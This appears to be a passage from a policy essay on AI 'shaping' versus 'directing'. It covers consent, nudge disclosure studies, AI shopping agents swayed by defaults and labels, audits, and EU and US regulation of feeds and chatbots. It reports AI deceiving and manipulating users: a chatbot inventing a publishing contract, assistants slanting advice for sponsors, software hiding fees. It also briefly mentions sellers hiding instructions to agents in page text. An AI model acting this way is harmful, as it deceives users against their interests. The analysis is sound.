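People who consider open direction the greater danger tend to assume that shaping is weak, and defenders of nudges tend to assume that it is easy to resist. The evidence supports the view that an ordinary nudge is weak when someone meets it once. It doesn't support the same view of defaults that people have little reason to revisit, and X's algorithm had a moderate effect on opinions within seven weeks. Even an effect of 1.4 percentage points can be worth a great deal to whoever controls the arrangement, since among a million savers it would put another 14,000 into Fund A.

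When people say shaping is easy to resist, they usually mean at a single moment. A user can leave X's algorithmic feed with one tap, but she will still follow the accounts she began to follow while using it. To undo the feed's influence, she would have to work out which accounts on her list she would never have found without the algorithm. She probably regards them all as her own choices, and in a sense they are. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that people who switch the algorithm off rarely do this.

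A saver's default may be just as hard to undo, for financial reasons. Suppose she has £10,000 in the default, Fund A, which grows by 4.5% a year after fees, while a similar fund with lower fees would grow by 5%. After 30 years she has about £37,500, compared with about £43,200 in the other fund. She could have switched with a tap at any time, but switching once she finds out won't recover the £5,700 difference.

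She would lose the same amount if an assistant had talked her into Fund A and she had then forgotten about it. Long-lasting consequences often come from the kind of decision, whether the AI shaped the choice or gave advice. The better reason to worry about shaping in particular is that it can continue without the person doing anything further. A feed influences her every time she opens the app, whereas an assistant usually does so only when she asks it something.

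There is little evidence that the effects of shaping last longer once the influence stops. Eight weeks after the bedtime campaign, the increase in late-night viewing had shrunk to about a quarter of its original size. The political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 also lost much of their effect within a month, though viewing habits and political opinions are too different for an exact comparison. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people who were still using their assigned feeds, so the figure of 0.12 standard deviations measures the effect while the influence continued.

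This advantage of shaping over advice could narrow as people use assistants more. Someone who asks the same assistant about her work, health and savings every day is also influenced continually. If its developer trains it to keep her coming back, the assistant has the same incentive to change her as a feed does.

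## Whether people can consent to a shaped environment

A feed that influences someone every day would be less troubling if she had agreed to it. Companies often say that users agreed by accepting the terms of service or by staying when they could have left. Whether this amounts to consent depends on what the user understood and what she would have lost by refusing.

### Four kinds of consent

A person can agree to each act of influence as it happens, as a patient agrees to an injection. She can agree in advance to a system that will influence her many times, as a new member agrees to a club's rules. If she could have opted out and didn't, other people may infer her consent. She may also approve of the influence after seeing the result. The table shows how each kind of consent applies to a ranked feed, a default, advice and a command.

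| Consent | Ranked feed | Default | Advice | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To each act | Impractical, since the feed ranks hundreds of items a day | Possible, but asking first turns the default into an ordinary question | Good, if she asked for the advice and knows whose interests it serves | Possible, if she can afford the penalty for refusing |
| In advance | Weak, if the ranking rule is vague or keeps changing | Good, if the rule is simple and published | Good, if the adviser's instructions stay the same | Good within agreed limits, as in an employment contract |
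| By not opting out | Weak, if leaving means losing contacts | Very weak, since defaults work on people who do nothing | Fairly good, since she can stop asking | Weak, if refusing could cost her job |
| By later endorsement | Doubtful, since the feed may have changed her tastes | Doubtful, since people grow attached to what they have | Doubtful, since the advice may have changed her mind | Somewhat better, since an order needn't change her views |

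Advice does well on the first row because the saver starts the exchange. Shaping is most likely to do well when the saver consents in advance. If she tells the app to list the cheapest fund first, she has agreed to a rule she understands, and she can check whether the app follows it. She has agreed to much less if she accepts "personalisation" by software that learns, because the software may arrange her screen quite differently six months later. Chat assistants share this weakness, because a provider can change an assistant's instructions after she has come to trust it.

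Consent sets clearer limits on commands than on a shaped environment. An employee who signs a contract agrees to take certain kinds of orders, and she can usually tell when an order goes beyond the contract. A user who has agreed to personalisation has no comparable limit by which to judge what her screen shows her.

### Consent by not opting out

When an employer enrols workers in a pension automatically, those who stay probably include some who are glad to be enrolled, some who don't care and some who never noticed, and the employer's records don't show which are which.

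*The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2018) reports an experiment that helps to separate these groups. Students at six universities imagined working for a firm with an attractive savings account, into which they could pay up to 8% of their salary each month. Some said whether they would join a plan that saved the full 8% automatically until they cancelled it. Others imagined that the government had required employers to enrol everyone in the same plan, and said whether they would opt out.

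| | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would join if asked | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| Would stay if enrolled automatically | 42–55% | 68–70% | 60–65% |
| Dislike the government's automatic enrolment | 53% | 28% | 42% |
| Dislike it, among those who would join if asked | 59% | 26% | 42% |

The ranges come from two versions of the questionnaire with the questions in different orders. In all three countries, some people apparently turned down an arrangement they would have chosen for themselves. Arad and Rubinstein suggest this is *reactance*, a tendency to resist pressure on one's freedom to choose.

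The last row matters most for consent. Choice architects often defend a default by saying that people would have agreed to it. Many of these students would have agreed but still disliked the government enrolling them without asking. The choices were hypothetical and the questionnaire required an answer, so inertia could not keep anyone in the scheme. In a real scheme, many people who dislike the default would probably stay in it, and the participation rate would then overstate how many had consented.

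Arad and Rubinstein also asked whether people would accept a less effective policy to avoid a method they disliked. In one scenario, the government could make workplace cafeterias put green labels on healthy food or play background music that steers people away from unhealthy food without their awareness. Between 55% and 67% preferred the labels even when the music would work better. Resistance to rearranged menus was lower. Among people who thought the government should do something about diet, 21% to 37% would choose a less effective phone app with nutritional information over having restaurants list the healthiest dishes first. Most of the others chose whichever method worked better.

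Who chose the music also mattered. In Israel, 45% disliked it when the government required it, but only 18% did when an employer chose it. In the United States, the figure fell from 31% to 14%. The drop in Germany, from 35% to 25%, could be due to chance. People in Germany and Israel agreed more strongly that their diet was none of an employer's business than that it was none of the government's, so the difference isn't explained by a belief that diet is an employer's business.

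Concern about manipulation was one of the main predictors of opposition to the government's music. But about half of the people who didn't oppose it were also concerned about manipulation, so even when a majority supports a nudge, many of its supporters may be uneasy about it.

Other surveys also find that people prefer open methods to less open ones. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, points out that this evidence is flawed because the surveys usually compare methods that differ in more than openness. In one, people preferred a policy of telling employees about the benefits of a medical plan to one of enrolling them by default. The first policy is more visible, but it also gives employees information and leaves the decision to them. The comparison of labels with music has the same problem. When experimenters gave people the same default with and without a disclosure, the disclosure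 mostly made no difference to how satisfied or free they felt. People may care less about whether an influence is hidden than about whether it gives them something to think about.

Some people have no realistic way to opt out. Kane's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* gives the example of rideshare drivers in California who have begun to organise against self-driving cars because they fear losing their work. A driver can't opt out of that change by deleting an app, so we can't tell whether she agrees to it from the fact that she keeps driving.

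### What happens when people know about a nudge

A choice architect could strengthen people's consent to a nudge by telling them about it. If Bovens is right that nudges work best unseen, telling them could also make the nudge less effective. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Warning* with hypothetical advance directives, documents in which people record how they want doctors to treat them if they become too ill to say. The participants, mostly well educated and about 50 years old on average, stated their wishes on five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. Their forms, assigned at random, had either the life-prolonging or the comfort-focused answers already ticked.

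Half the participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form and half afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing pre-ticked. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| | Comfort ticked at first | Prolonging life ticked at first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
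| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

Telling people about the default beforehand seems to have weakened its effect without removing it. The disclosure also said that other participants had received the opposite default, so people had little reason to treat the ticks as a recommendation.

In a laboratory experiment with real money, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018, *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*) set a default of giving €8 of a €10 fee to cut carbon emissions. Michaelsen considers this a high stake for this kind of research. The default raised contributions, and it worked about as well when the researchers disclosed its likely influence, its purpose or both.

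*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), a later meta-analysis of 117 results from 23 publications, estimates that disclosure makes nudges slightly *more* effective, by 0.12 standard deviations. This increase may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias reduce it to roughly zero, though a third raises it to 0.40, and it disappears in the studies that included a group with no nudge. Some of the disclosures also asked participants to help the researchers, and that request may explain part of the increase. The safest conclusion is that telling people about a default usually changes its effect very little. This may not hold for other kinds of nudge, since 88% of the results concern defaults, or in the field, where only two of the studies took place.

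This helps anyone who sets a good default. A pension scheme can explain why it enrols people automatically and still expect most of them to stay, so it has no need to hide anything. But if disclosure doesn't weaken a good default, it probably won't weaken a bad one much either. A saver in an expensive fund may stay there despite a note about it. "Sponsored" labels and general warnings likewise did little to protect people in the bookshop and autocomplete experiments.

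If a default still influences people's choices after it is disclosed, they may have understood the disclosure and agreed, or they may never have taken it in. Michaelsen reports that in several studies only about half of the participants, or fewer, could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. In another pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed that an option was preselected, and nearly 60% did when a message pointed it out. So researchers know fairly well how disclosing a default affects people, but much less about how understanding it does.

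Two exceptions suggest that disclosure can matter when people don't share the aim. In one experiment that Michaelsen describes, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% after a disclosure. In another, people chose amenities for an imaginary apartment, and disclosure made them less likely to accept luxury extras but not environmentally friendly ones. Commercial defaults often resemble the luxury extras, so disclosure may protect customers better than the overall average suggests. Researchers would need to test this with larger sums and aims that people dislike.

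### When the influence produces the approval

A year after the app put her in Fund A, a saver might say she is happy with it, but she might have been equally happy with Fund C if the app had put her there. This makes it difficult to defend the default by citing her approval, although that defense seems to fit Thaler and Sunstein's practice of judging nudges by people's own standards.

Loewenstein and colleagues' second form shows that a default can still influence people's choices after they have been told about it. By then everyone knew that their first default had been assigned at random, and nothing on the new form was ticked. People who had started with the comfort answers still chose comfort 11 percentage points more often than the other group. Because the groups were random, at least roughly 11 in 100 answers must have depended on the first default. Anyone who looked at only one group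 would have concluded that its members had freely reconsidered and confirmed their choice.

People may have thought of reasons for the pre-ticked answers while filling in the first form, or they may have wanted to be consistent. But when it came to their broader goals, around 80% said they would rather relieve pain than live as long as possible, whichever answers were pre-ticked. Later approval therefore seems more trustworthy where people already have firm views.

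The provider could randomly start half of its new savers in Fund A and half in Fund C, then ask everyone a year later which fund they prefer. If each group prefers its own fund, their approval is little evidence about the funds themselves, but if both groups prefer C, the default can't explain the result. The same test would work for advice, with the assistant recommending A to half of the savers and C to the rest. It would be much harder to run for a feed, because people who switched on X's algorithm followed new accounts, and their feeds then diverged.

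Approval can have value even when an influence produced it. A person may come to love opera because a friend kept taking her, and she has no reason to disown that love. One natural condition for counting such approval is that she would still approve after learning how she came to like opera. The experiment on advance directives shows that this condition isn't enough, because the participants learned about the default and its effect persisted. A fair chance to try the alternative would also help.

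### The illusion of opting

Some decisions don't let a person try both options. Someone who spends ten years as a nurse can't also spend those years as a programmer and then compare the two careers. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI poses a special danger in such cases. Ji draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who distinguished three ways of entering a new life. In *opting*, a person faces a transforming and usually irreversible choice and makes it her own. In *converting*, something coerces her into a new set of values. In *drifting*, she ends up in a new life through inertia or circumstance.

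Ji claims that AI can make drifting or converting look like opting. Suppose a system ranks careers for a student and puts programming first, with a high predicted chance of employment. She applies, and everyone, including her, thinks she has made a deliberate decision. But the ranking may have determined which careers seemed realistic before she had worked out what she wanted. The score may also make her future look more certain than it is, because it doesn't cover what becoming a programmer will be like for her.

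One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and told him where to meet an agent. No agent came, so he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

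The example has little to do with shaping, since the chatbot explicitly told the guard false things and instructed him to go to a meeting. Ji's second example, a student who chooses computer science shortly before AI reduces the number of entry-level jobs, needn't involve any particular system influencing her. The argument is about AI's role in large decisions generally, and Ji lists ranking, formatting and simulated advice together as ways for AI to affect them, so it can't show that shaping is worse than directing. At most, shaping may lead more often to drifting, since a person can follow a ranked path without ever facing a question, while persistent advice comes closer to converting.

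The argument does reveal a gap in the four kinds of consent. They all depend on the person having a rough idea of what she wants and being able to compare the influence with it. A student choosing a career may still be forming that idea, and the system may help form it. Parents and teachers also help form people's ideas of what they want, so this can't be wrong in itself. Ji proposes that AI systems should state the limits of prediction and fit their guidance to people's circumstances, and that when a path fails, someone should help to repair the loss of the alternatives. The last proposal is the most demanding, because someone would have to establish which alternatives the person gave up because of the AI.

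Ji does not measure how common the illusion is. Doing so would be hard, because a student who thought carefully about a ranking and one who merely followed it may submit the same application.

### When an AI agent does the choosing

A saver may avoid the app's screen by asking an AI agent to choose a fund for her. The order of the list and the ticked box then influence the agent instead of her. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* that people who delegate a task this way assume the result won't depend on superficial cues or arbitrary order.

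Cherep and colleagues tested the assumption with 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. An agent compared two similar products in an online shop and put one in the basket. In some trials, the researchers added a line to one product's page, such as "This product is a best seller!" For comparison, 30 people made 50 such choices each. The added lines shifted people's choices by an average of 9.9 percentage points, and the order of the products shifted them by 4. The agents generally reacted more strongly than people did to these features and to price and ratings, and some of their shifts exceeded 90 points. The agents didn't know what their users cared about in these trials, so a clearer request might have made the shifts smaller.

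More reasoning doesn't stop nudges from influencing AI agents. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents built on six newer models to a simulated grocery shop. Some found a product preselected in each category, while others saw a label about other customers' opinions. With reasoning turned up, the estimated share that kept the preselected product fell from 92% to 86%, but the share that followed the label rose from 96% to 98%. The drop came mainly from the larger models, and the rise mainly from the smaller ones.

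Decision models, a recently introduced and cheaper kind of agent that chooses among options without writing any text, may be even easier to steer with a default. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) tested three of them in a similar shop with two products in each category. Without a nudge, the models picked the target product 47% to 49% of the time, which is about chance. They picked it 97.5% to 99.9% of the time when it was preselected, and 75% to 96% of the time when it was labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category.

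These figures don't by themselves show that the agents chose badly. A label reporting high customer satisfaction is a reason to buy a product if the label is true, and keeping a preselected product doesn't hurt the user when the alternative is just as good. But a seller could use the same cues to promote a worse product. Sunstein hopes that choice engines will correct people's biases, but an engine that keeps almost every preselected product would have a strong bias of its own.

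Sellers' pages may already be adapting to AI agents. *Mecha-nudges* are changes that influence agents without making a page noticeably worse for people. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* analyses over six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, and measures how much a listing's text helps a model predict whether an AI shopping assistant would select the product. After ChatGPT's release, this measure rose by more than 40% of the maximum possible increase, while a study with human readers found little or no change. The rise doesn't mean that agents now select more of the products, since a clearer listing can also make rejection easier to predict. It also doesn't show that sellers meant to influence agents, as some may have copied successful listings. But it suggests that the text agents respond to can change without shoppers noticing.

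A user who delegates a purchase to an AI agent has agreed in advance to let it choose, but it's a stretch to say she has also agreed to let sellers steer it. She never sees the page, so she doesn't know about each nudge and can't consent to it or opt out. The difference between shaping and directing also matters less to her here, because she sees only what arrives, whether the seller preselected a product or hid an instruction to the agent in the page's text.

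Her later approval means more than usual in one respect, because the nudge influenced the agent rather than her tastes. If she likes the product, the nudge is less likely to have produced that opinion. But she lacks a comparison, since she may never learn that the other product was cheaper. An agent could show her the closest alternative, with its price, before it pays. She could then consent to the purchase itself, although the agent would still have chosen which alternative to show.

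## Whether auditors and regulators can see each mode

When people can't judge an influence themselves, they depend on someone else, such as a regulator or a researcher with a few hundred test accounts, to find it and get it corrected. Those investigators need evidence, and critics of shaping expect them to find less when the influence is a ranking than when it is an instruction, because a ranking contains no message that anyone could forward.

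### What each mode leaves behind

| Influence | Evidence | Who has it | Who might complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | One rule, and the share of people who keep it | Anyone who opens an account can see the rule | Few people, but one complaint can cover everybody |
| Personalised ranking | A different screen for each person | The company has all of them, each user only her own | Few people, since no single screen looks wrong |
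| Chat advice | A transcript with the exact words | The user and the company | A user who comes to doubt the advice |
| Command | A message or log entry, often with a penalty for refusing | Both sides | Often the person who received it |

Glaeser's worry that soft measures are hard to monitor applies better to personalised rankings than to fixed defaults, which a journalist can confirm by opening an account. Suppose the savings provider's software puts Fund A first for 60% of the savers it classes as anxious and 40% of the others. A saver's screenshot would show only an ordinary list of funds, not the difference between the two groups.

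A saver who consults the assistant can show an ombudsman the answer she received. But the transcript doesn't include the provider's hidden instructions, and she may be the only outsider who has seen the conversation. A thousand savers could receive the same slanted answer in private, and each complaint would look like an isolated mistake.

How much outsiders can see seems to depend more on personalisation and privacy than on the mode. They can easily examine a fixed default or a standing order to all employees, but they struggle to examine a personalised list or a private chat.

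### Testing a ranking from outside

The simplest audit of a ranking uses test accounts. Researchers create accounts that differ in one respect, such as how anxiously they behave, and record what the app shows each of them. The number they need depends on the size of the difference. If the app puts Fund A first for a share *p* of one group and *q* of the other, the usual approximation for the number of accounts in each group is

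*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Researchers need about 94 accounts of each kind to detect a difference between shares of 60% and 40%, and about 2,450 of each kind for shares of 52% and 48%.

An audit using test accounts establishes what the software shows to whom, but not whether it changed anyone's choice, because no real person with savings or opinions is using the accounts. A feed that learns from behaviour may also treat test accounts differently from real people. Researchers can avoid that problem by asking users to donate their own records, though volunteers may not be typical.

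Measuring the effect on people requires a randomised test. Researchers have run such tests on X without the company's help. Gauthier and colleagues paid users to switch feeds, and Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked posts in the browser. But such studies reach a few thousand people at most. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 20% to 21% in the share of savers who choose Fund A would take about 25,600 people in each group. A large platform can easily run a test of that size on its own users, so the best evidence about a ranking's effect may already exist inside the company.

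TikTok had evidence of this kind. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which showed that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive certain design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16 in February 2022, was in that group, and his feed had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded answers from TikTok in August 2026. Comparing the two groups might have helped a regulator judge how the feed affected people, but outsiders did not learn that the groups existed until years later.

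### Testing an assistant from outside

An auditor can put the same question to an assistant a hundred times and keep every answer. The difficulty is knowing what it would have said without a commercial motive. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* defines commercial influence as the difference between those two situations:

Influence = P(*x* | do(*π*), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*)

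Here *x* is the promoted product, *u* the user's preferences and *c* the context. The first term is the probability that the system recommends the product when the commercial intervention *π* is in place, and the second is the probability without it. If the savings assistant recommends Fund A in 46 of 100 conversations with the provider's secret instruction and in 20 of 100 without it, the instruction's influence is 26 percentage points. An outsider can estimate the 46% by asking the assistant repeatedly, but only someone who can remove the instruction can measure the 20%. The experiments on sponsored flights could measure both rates because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves.

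Advertising text inserted into an answer is easier to detect than *framing*, in which the assistant changes its emphasis without adding a separate advertisement. The paper cites software that identifies inserted advertising with high accuracy, but that result doesn't extend to framing. If the savings assistant describes Fund A warmly and the other funds flatly, an auditor may find no individual sentence to object to, and she can't prove from the answer alone that anyone slanted it.

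Chats also raise a greater privacy problem than rankings, because a transcript may include the saver's account of her health or her divorce, while a log of which funds the app displayed contains little information about her. Giving researchers large collections of transcripts would therefore need stricter safeguards.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright. The ban in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, has four conditions:

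1. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. They cause someone to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

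None of the conditions depends on the mode, so the ban covers chatbots as well as rankings. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a chatbot that impersonates a friend or relative. They also cover systems that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The software that learned to hide the fee table from anxious savers could therefore fall under the ban, even though no employee knew about it.

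The last condition is the hardest to meet. The Act's recitals count serious effects on people's financial interests as harm, but they also say that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative. A regulator would have to show that losing several thousand pounds over 30 years is significant harm, and that the app had appreciably impaired savers' ability to decide. Most commercial steering, whether by list or by chat, would probably not meet both tests.

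### What the Digital Services Act requires of feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act sets much more detailed rules for *online platforms*, services such as social networks and marketplaces that store what users post and spread it to the public. It adds duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | What it requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
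| 25 | No interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their free and informed decisions | Online platforms, except small firms |
| 27 | A plain statement of the main factors behind recommendations and any options for changing them | Online platforms, except small firms |
| 34 and 35 | Yearly assessment of systemic risks, including those from recommender design, and measures to reduce them | Very large platforms and search engines |
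| 38 | At least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Very large platforms and search engines |
| 40 | Data and explanations of algorithms for regulators, and data for approved researchers studying systemic risks | Very large platforms and search engines |

These duties are limited. A platform can satisfy much of Article 27 by naming likes, shares and viewing time as factors in its recommendations, which won't tell a user why she saw a particular video. Article 25 excludes practices already covered by the EU's consumer and data protection laws, so it leaves out many tricks that sellers use on shoppers. The feed without profiling helps only people who choose it.

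Researchers have also had trouble getting data. TikTok faced preliminary findings on researchers' access in October 2025 and made commitments on advertising transparency that December, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok’s “addictive design” breaches the DSA*. The same month, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. The fine was for the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark, gaps in X's archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers.

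These rules mostly don't cover an ordinary chatbot, because it answers one user in private instead of spreading content to the public. A chatbot that searches the web can count as a search engine, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. Very large search engines must, among other duties, assess risks and provide access to data, but Articles 25 and 27 apply only to platforms.

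The AI Act fills part of the gap. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't require them to disclose whose interests the AI serves. The voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation among the risks developers should assess.

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has used the risk rules to challenge the design of feeds. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the Act. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors spent on the app at night (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission drew on the company's internal data, published research and interviews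 with addiction experts. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook. According to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026), Meta must change key features or face a fine that could reach billions of euros.

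A second TikTok case, announced on 6 November, concerns the ranking more directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness or body image. Officials told journalists that, to their knowledge, no regulator had taken such an action before against a recommender built on engagement. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. One such video looks harmless, but officials argued that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable viewer. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

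The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official told reporters that they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The investigators concluded that TikTok's remedies don't work well, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

This is probably the best evidence against the claim that shaping escapes oversight, because a regulator found a pattern that no single video or user could have revealed. But the evidence was hard to get. Martin reports that officials spent two and a half years developing their methods and had legal powers to demand internal documents. They keep the methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which makes it harder for independent researchers to check the results.

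None of these findings is final. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) explains that in the February case, TikTok can examine the files and reply before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be more than €1.8 billion based on estimated 2025 turnover of over €30 billion.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 of the proposal resembles the ban on manipulative design in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but would apply to every trader with an online interface, not just platforms. It would therefore close the gap left by Article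 25.

The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). This lets consumer law apply to a feed whose design keeps someone scrolling, even if she never buys anything. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a child-protection proposal from September, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

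Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, based on reports of a leaked draft, lists ten designs that would be illegal in all circumstances, including making cancellation disproportionately harder than signing up and preselecting options that add extra products. The list might not cover the savings app, since preselecting Fund A adds nothing to the order. A regulator would then have to rely on the general ban. The draft also had rules for shopping agents and for chatbots that simulate personal relationships.

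The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would give adults an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). This is in tension with the Commission's case against TikTok, which objected that users could easily dismiss the app's time-management tools. *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, an analysis by the law firm Schjødt, interprets the findings as a demand to redesign core features instead of relying on optional controls. The evidence on defaults suggests that many people would not use the switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. By contrast, a technology trade association objects that the proposal duplicates existing law (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing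 EU Rules*).

The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal. It would apply 12 months after entering into force.

### Whether the law covers ranking more closely than advice

On consumer platforms, EU law now covers ranking in more detail than conversational advice. Besides the duties on recommenders, consumer law always bans hiding paid placement in search results, so a regulator who finds an undisclosed payment for a higher position doesn't have to prove that it misled anyone. A slanted chat answer falls under the general rules on misleading practices, so the regulator would have to show that it left out important information and was likely to affect the customer's decision. Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act requires an ordinary shopping assistant to state the main factors behind its recommendations or to offer a version without profiling.

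The rules for feeds are more detailed than those for chatbots, which counts against the claim that shaping escapes oversight more easily, at least in law. This may be partly because feeds became widespread first, and partly because legislators knew that rankings are hard to see from outside. A legal duty to explain a ranking helps only if somebody checks the explanation, and the cases against TikTok show how long that can take.

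The savings app could be an exception. EU law on investment services requires a firm that advises an ordinary client to explain in writing, before the transaction, how the advice suits that client. If the assistant's recommendation counts as investment advice, the provider must document why Fund A is right for this saver. An ordinary list of funds generally doesn't count as advice, so putting Fund A at the top creates no such record. Velez and colleagues suggest that overt persuasion is easier to regulate than covert persuasion. Licensed advice supports this claim better than private conversations with a general-purpose chatbot do.

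### Two American cases

The United States has no general equivalent of the Digital Services Act, so officials and families rely mostly on consumer protection and product liability law. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their clear consent and made it hard to cancel. The case concerned only the shaping of choices, and the government could show a court the screens customers had seen and count the steps needed to cancel.

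Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, after he died by suicide at 16. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT's design contributed to his death, which OpenAI disputes. The complaint quotes extensively from his conversations with the chatbot, which his parents found on his phone. They could read the conversations themselves, whereas the public learned about TikTok's control group only through a leak to journalists. But his parents found the conversations after his death, so the transcript had not led anyone to help him earlier.

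These cases suggest that courts can deal with shaping when the design is much the same for everyone, and with directing when somebody has the transcript. A personalised feed is harder for them to deal with. TikTok recently settled a case in Alabama, but EU officials told reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own.

### Advertising inside AI answers

Chatbot advertising tests whether disclosure works when a list and advice appear in the same reply. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* compares what six services had officially documented by May 2026.

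| Service | Documented practice |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled advertisements below answers for some users of the free and cheapest paid plans |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below answers, with a sentence explaining their connection to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summary |
| Meta AI | Conversations may inform advertising elsewhere on Meta's services; no information on paid placement in answers |
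| Perplexity | Product listings for which advertisers can't pay |
| Claude | No advertisements or paid product placements |

The separation between advertisements and answers is already weakening. In May 2026, PPC Land described a search for a coffee maker in Google's AI Mode, a conversational search service with over a billion monthly users. A paid listing appeared among the recommended coffee makers, in the same format as the others except for a small "Sponsored" tag. Juozas Kaziukenas, who published a screenshot of the results, argued that advertisements placed mid-conversation influence how people read the answer, even if they don't change its text.

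The label also doesn't show whether payment affected how the answer described the other products, as promotion did in the bookshop experiment. OpenAI states that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. An auditor could test this by asking the same shopping questions many times on accounts with and without advertising, and checking whether advertisers' products fare better on the accounts with advertising. She would have to make sure that both kinds of account used the same model, or the comparison would mean little.

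### What the laboratories' own rules cover

AI developers' own rules address slanted advice more directly than the law does. In its constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or misleading framing, even when every statement is true. It also treats influence that Claude would be unwilling to disclose as a warning sign of manipulation. Companies that build products on Claude may restrict what it talks about but may not turn it against users' basic interests.

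OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the company's assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own. It also counts it as a form of lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. By that standard, the savings assistant would be lying if it knew about the provider's fee and left it out.

These rules would prohibit much of the slanting in the answer, but they depend on training that doesn't always succeed and on how the model interprets instructions from the business that deploys it. In the bookshop study, models from both companies promoted sponsored books effectively when the researchers told them to. The rules also cover only what the model writes, not how a savings provider arranges the rest of its app.

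Publishing the two documents does help auditors, who can compare the answers they collect with a written standard. But neither document gives an outsider the right to see the hidden instructions behind an answer. She needs the company's cooperation or a regulator with the power to demand them.

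## Work platforms that can instruct or steer

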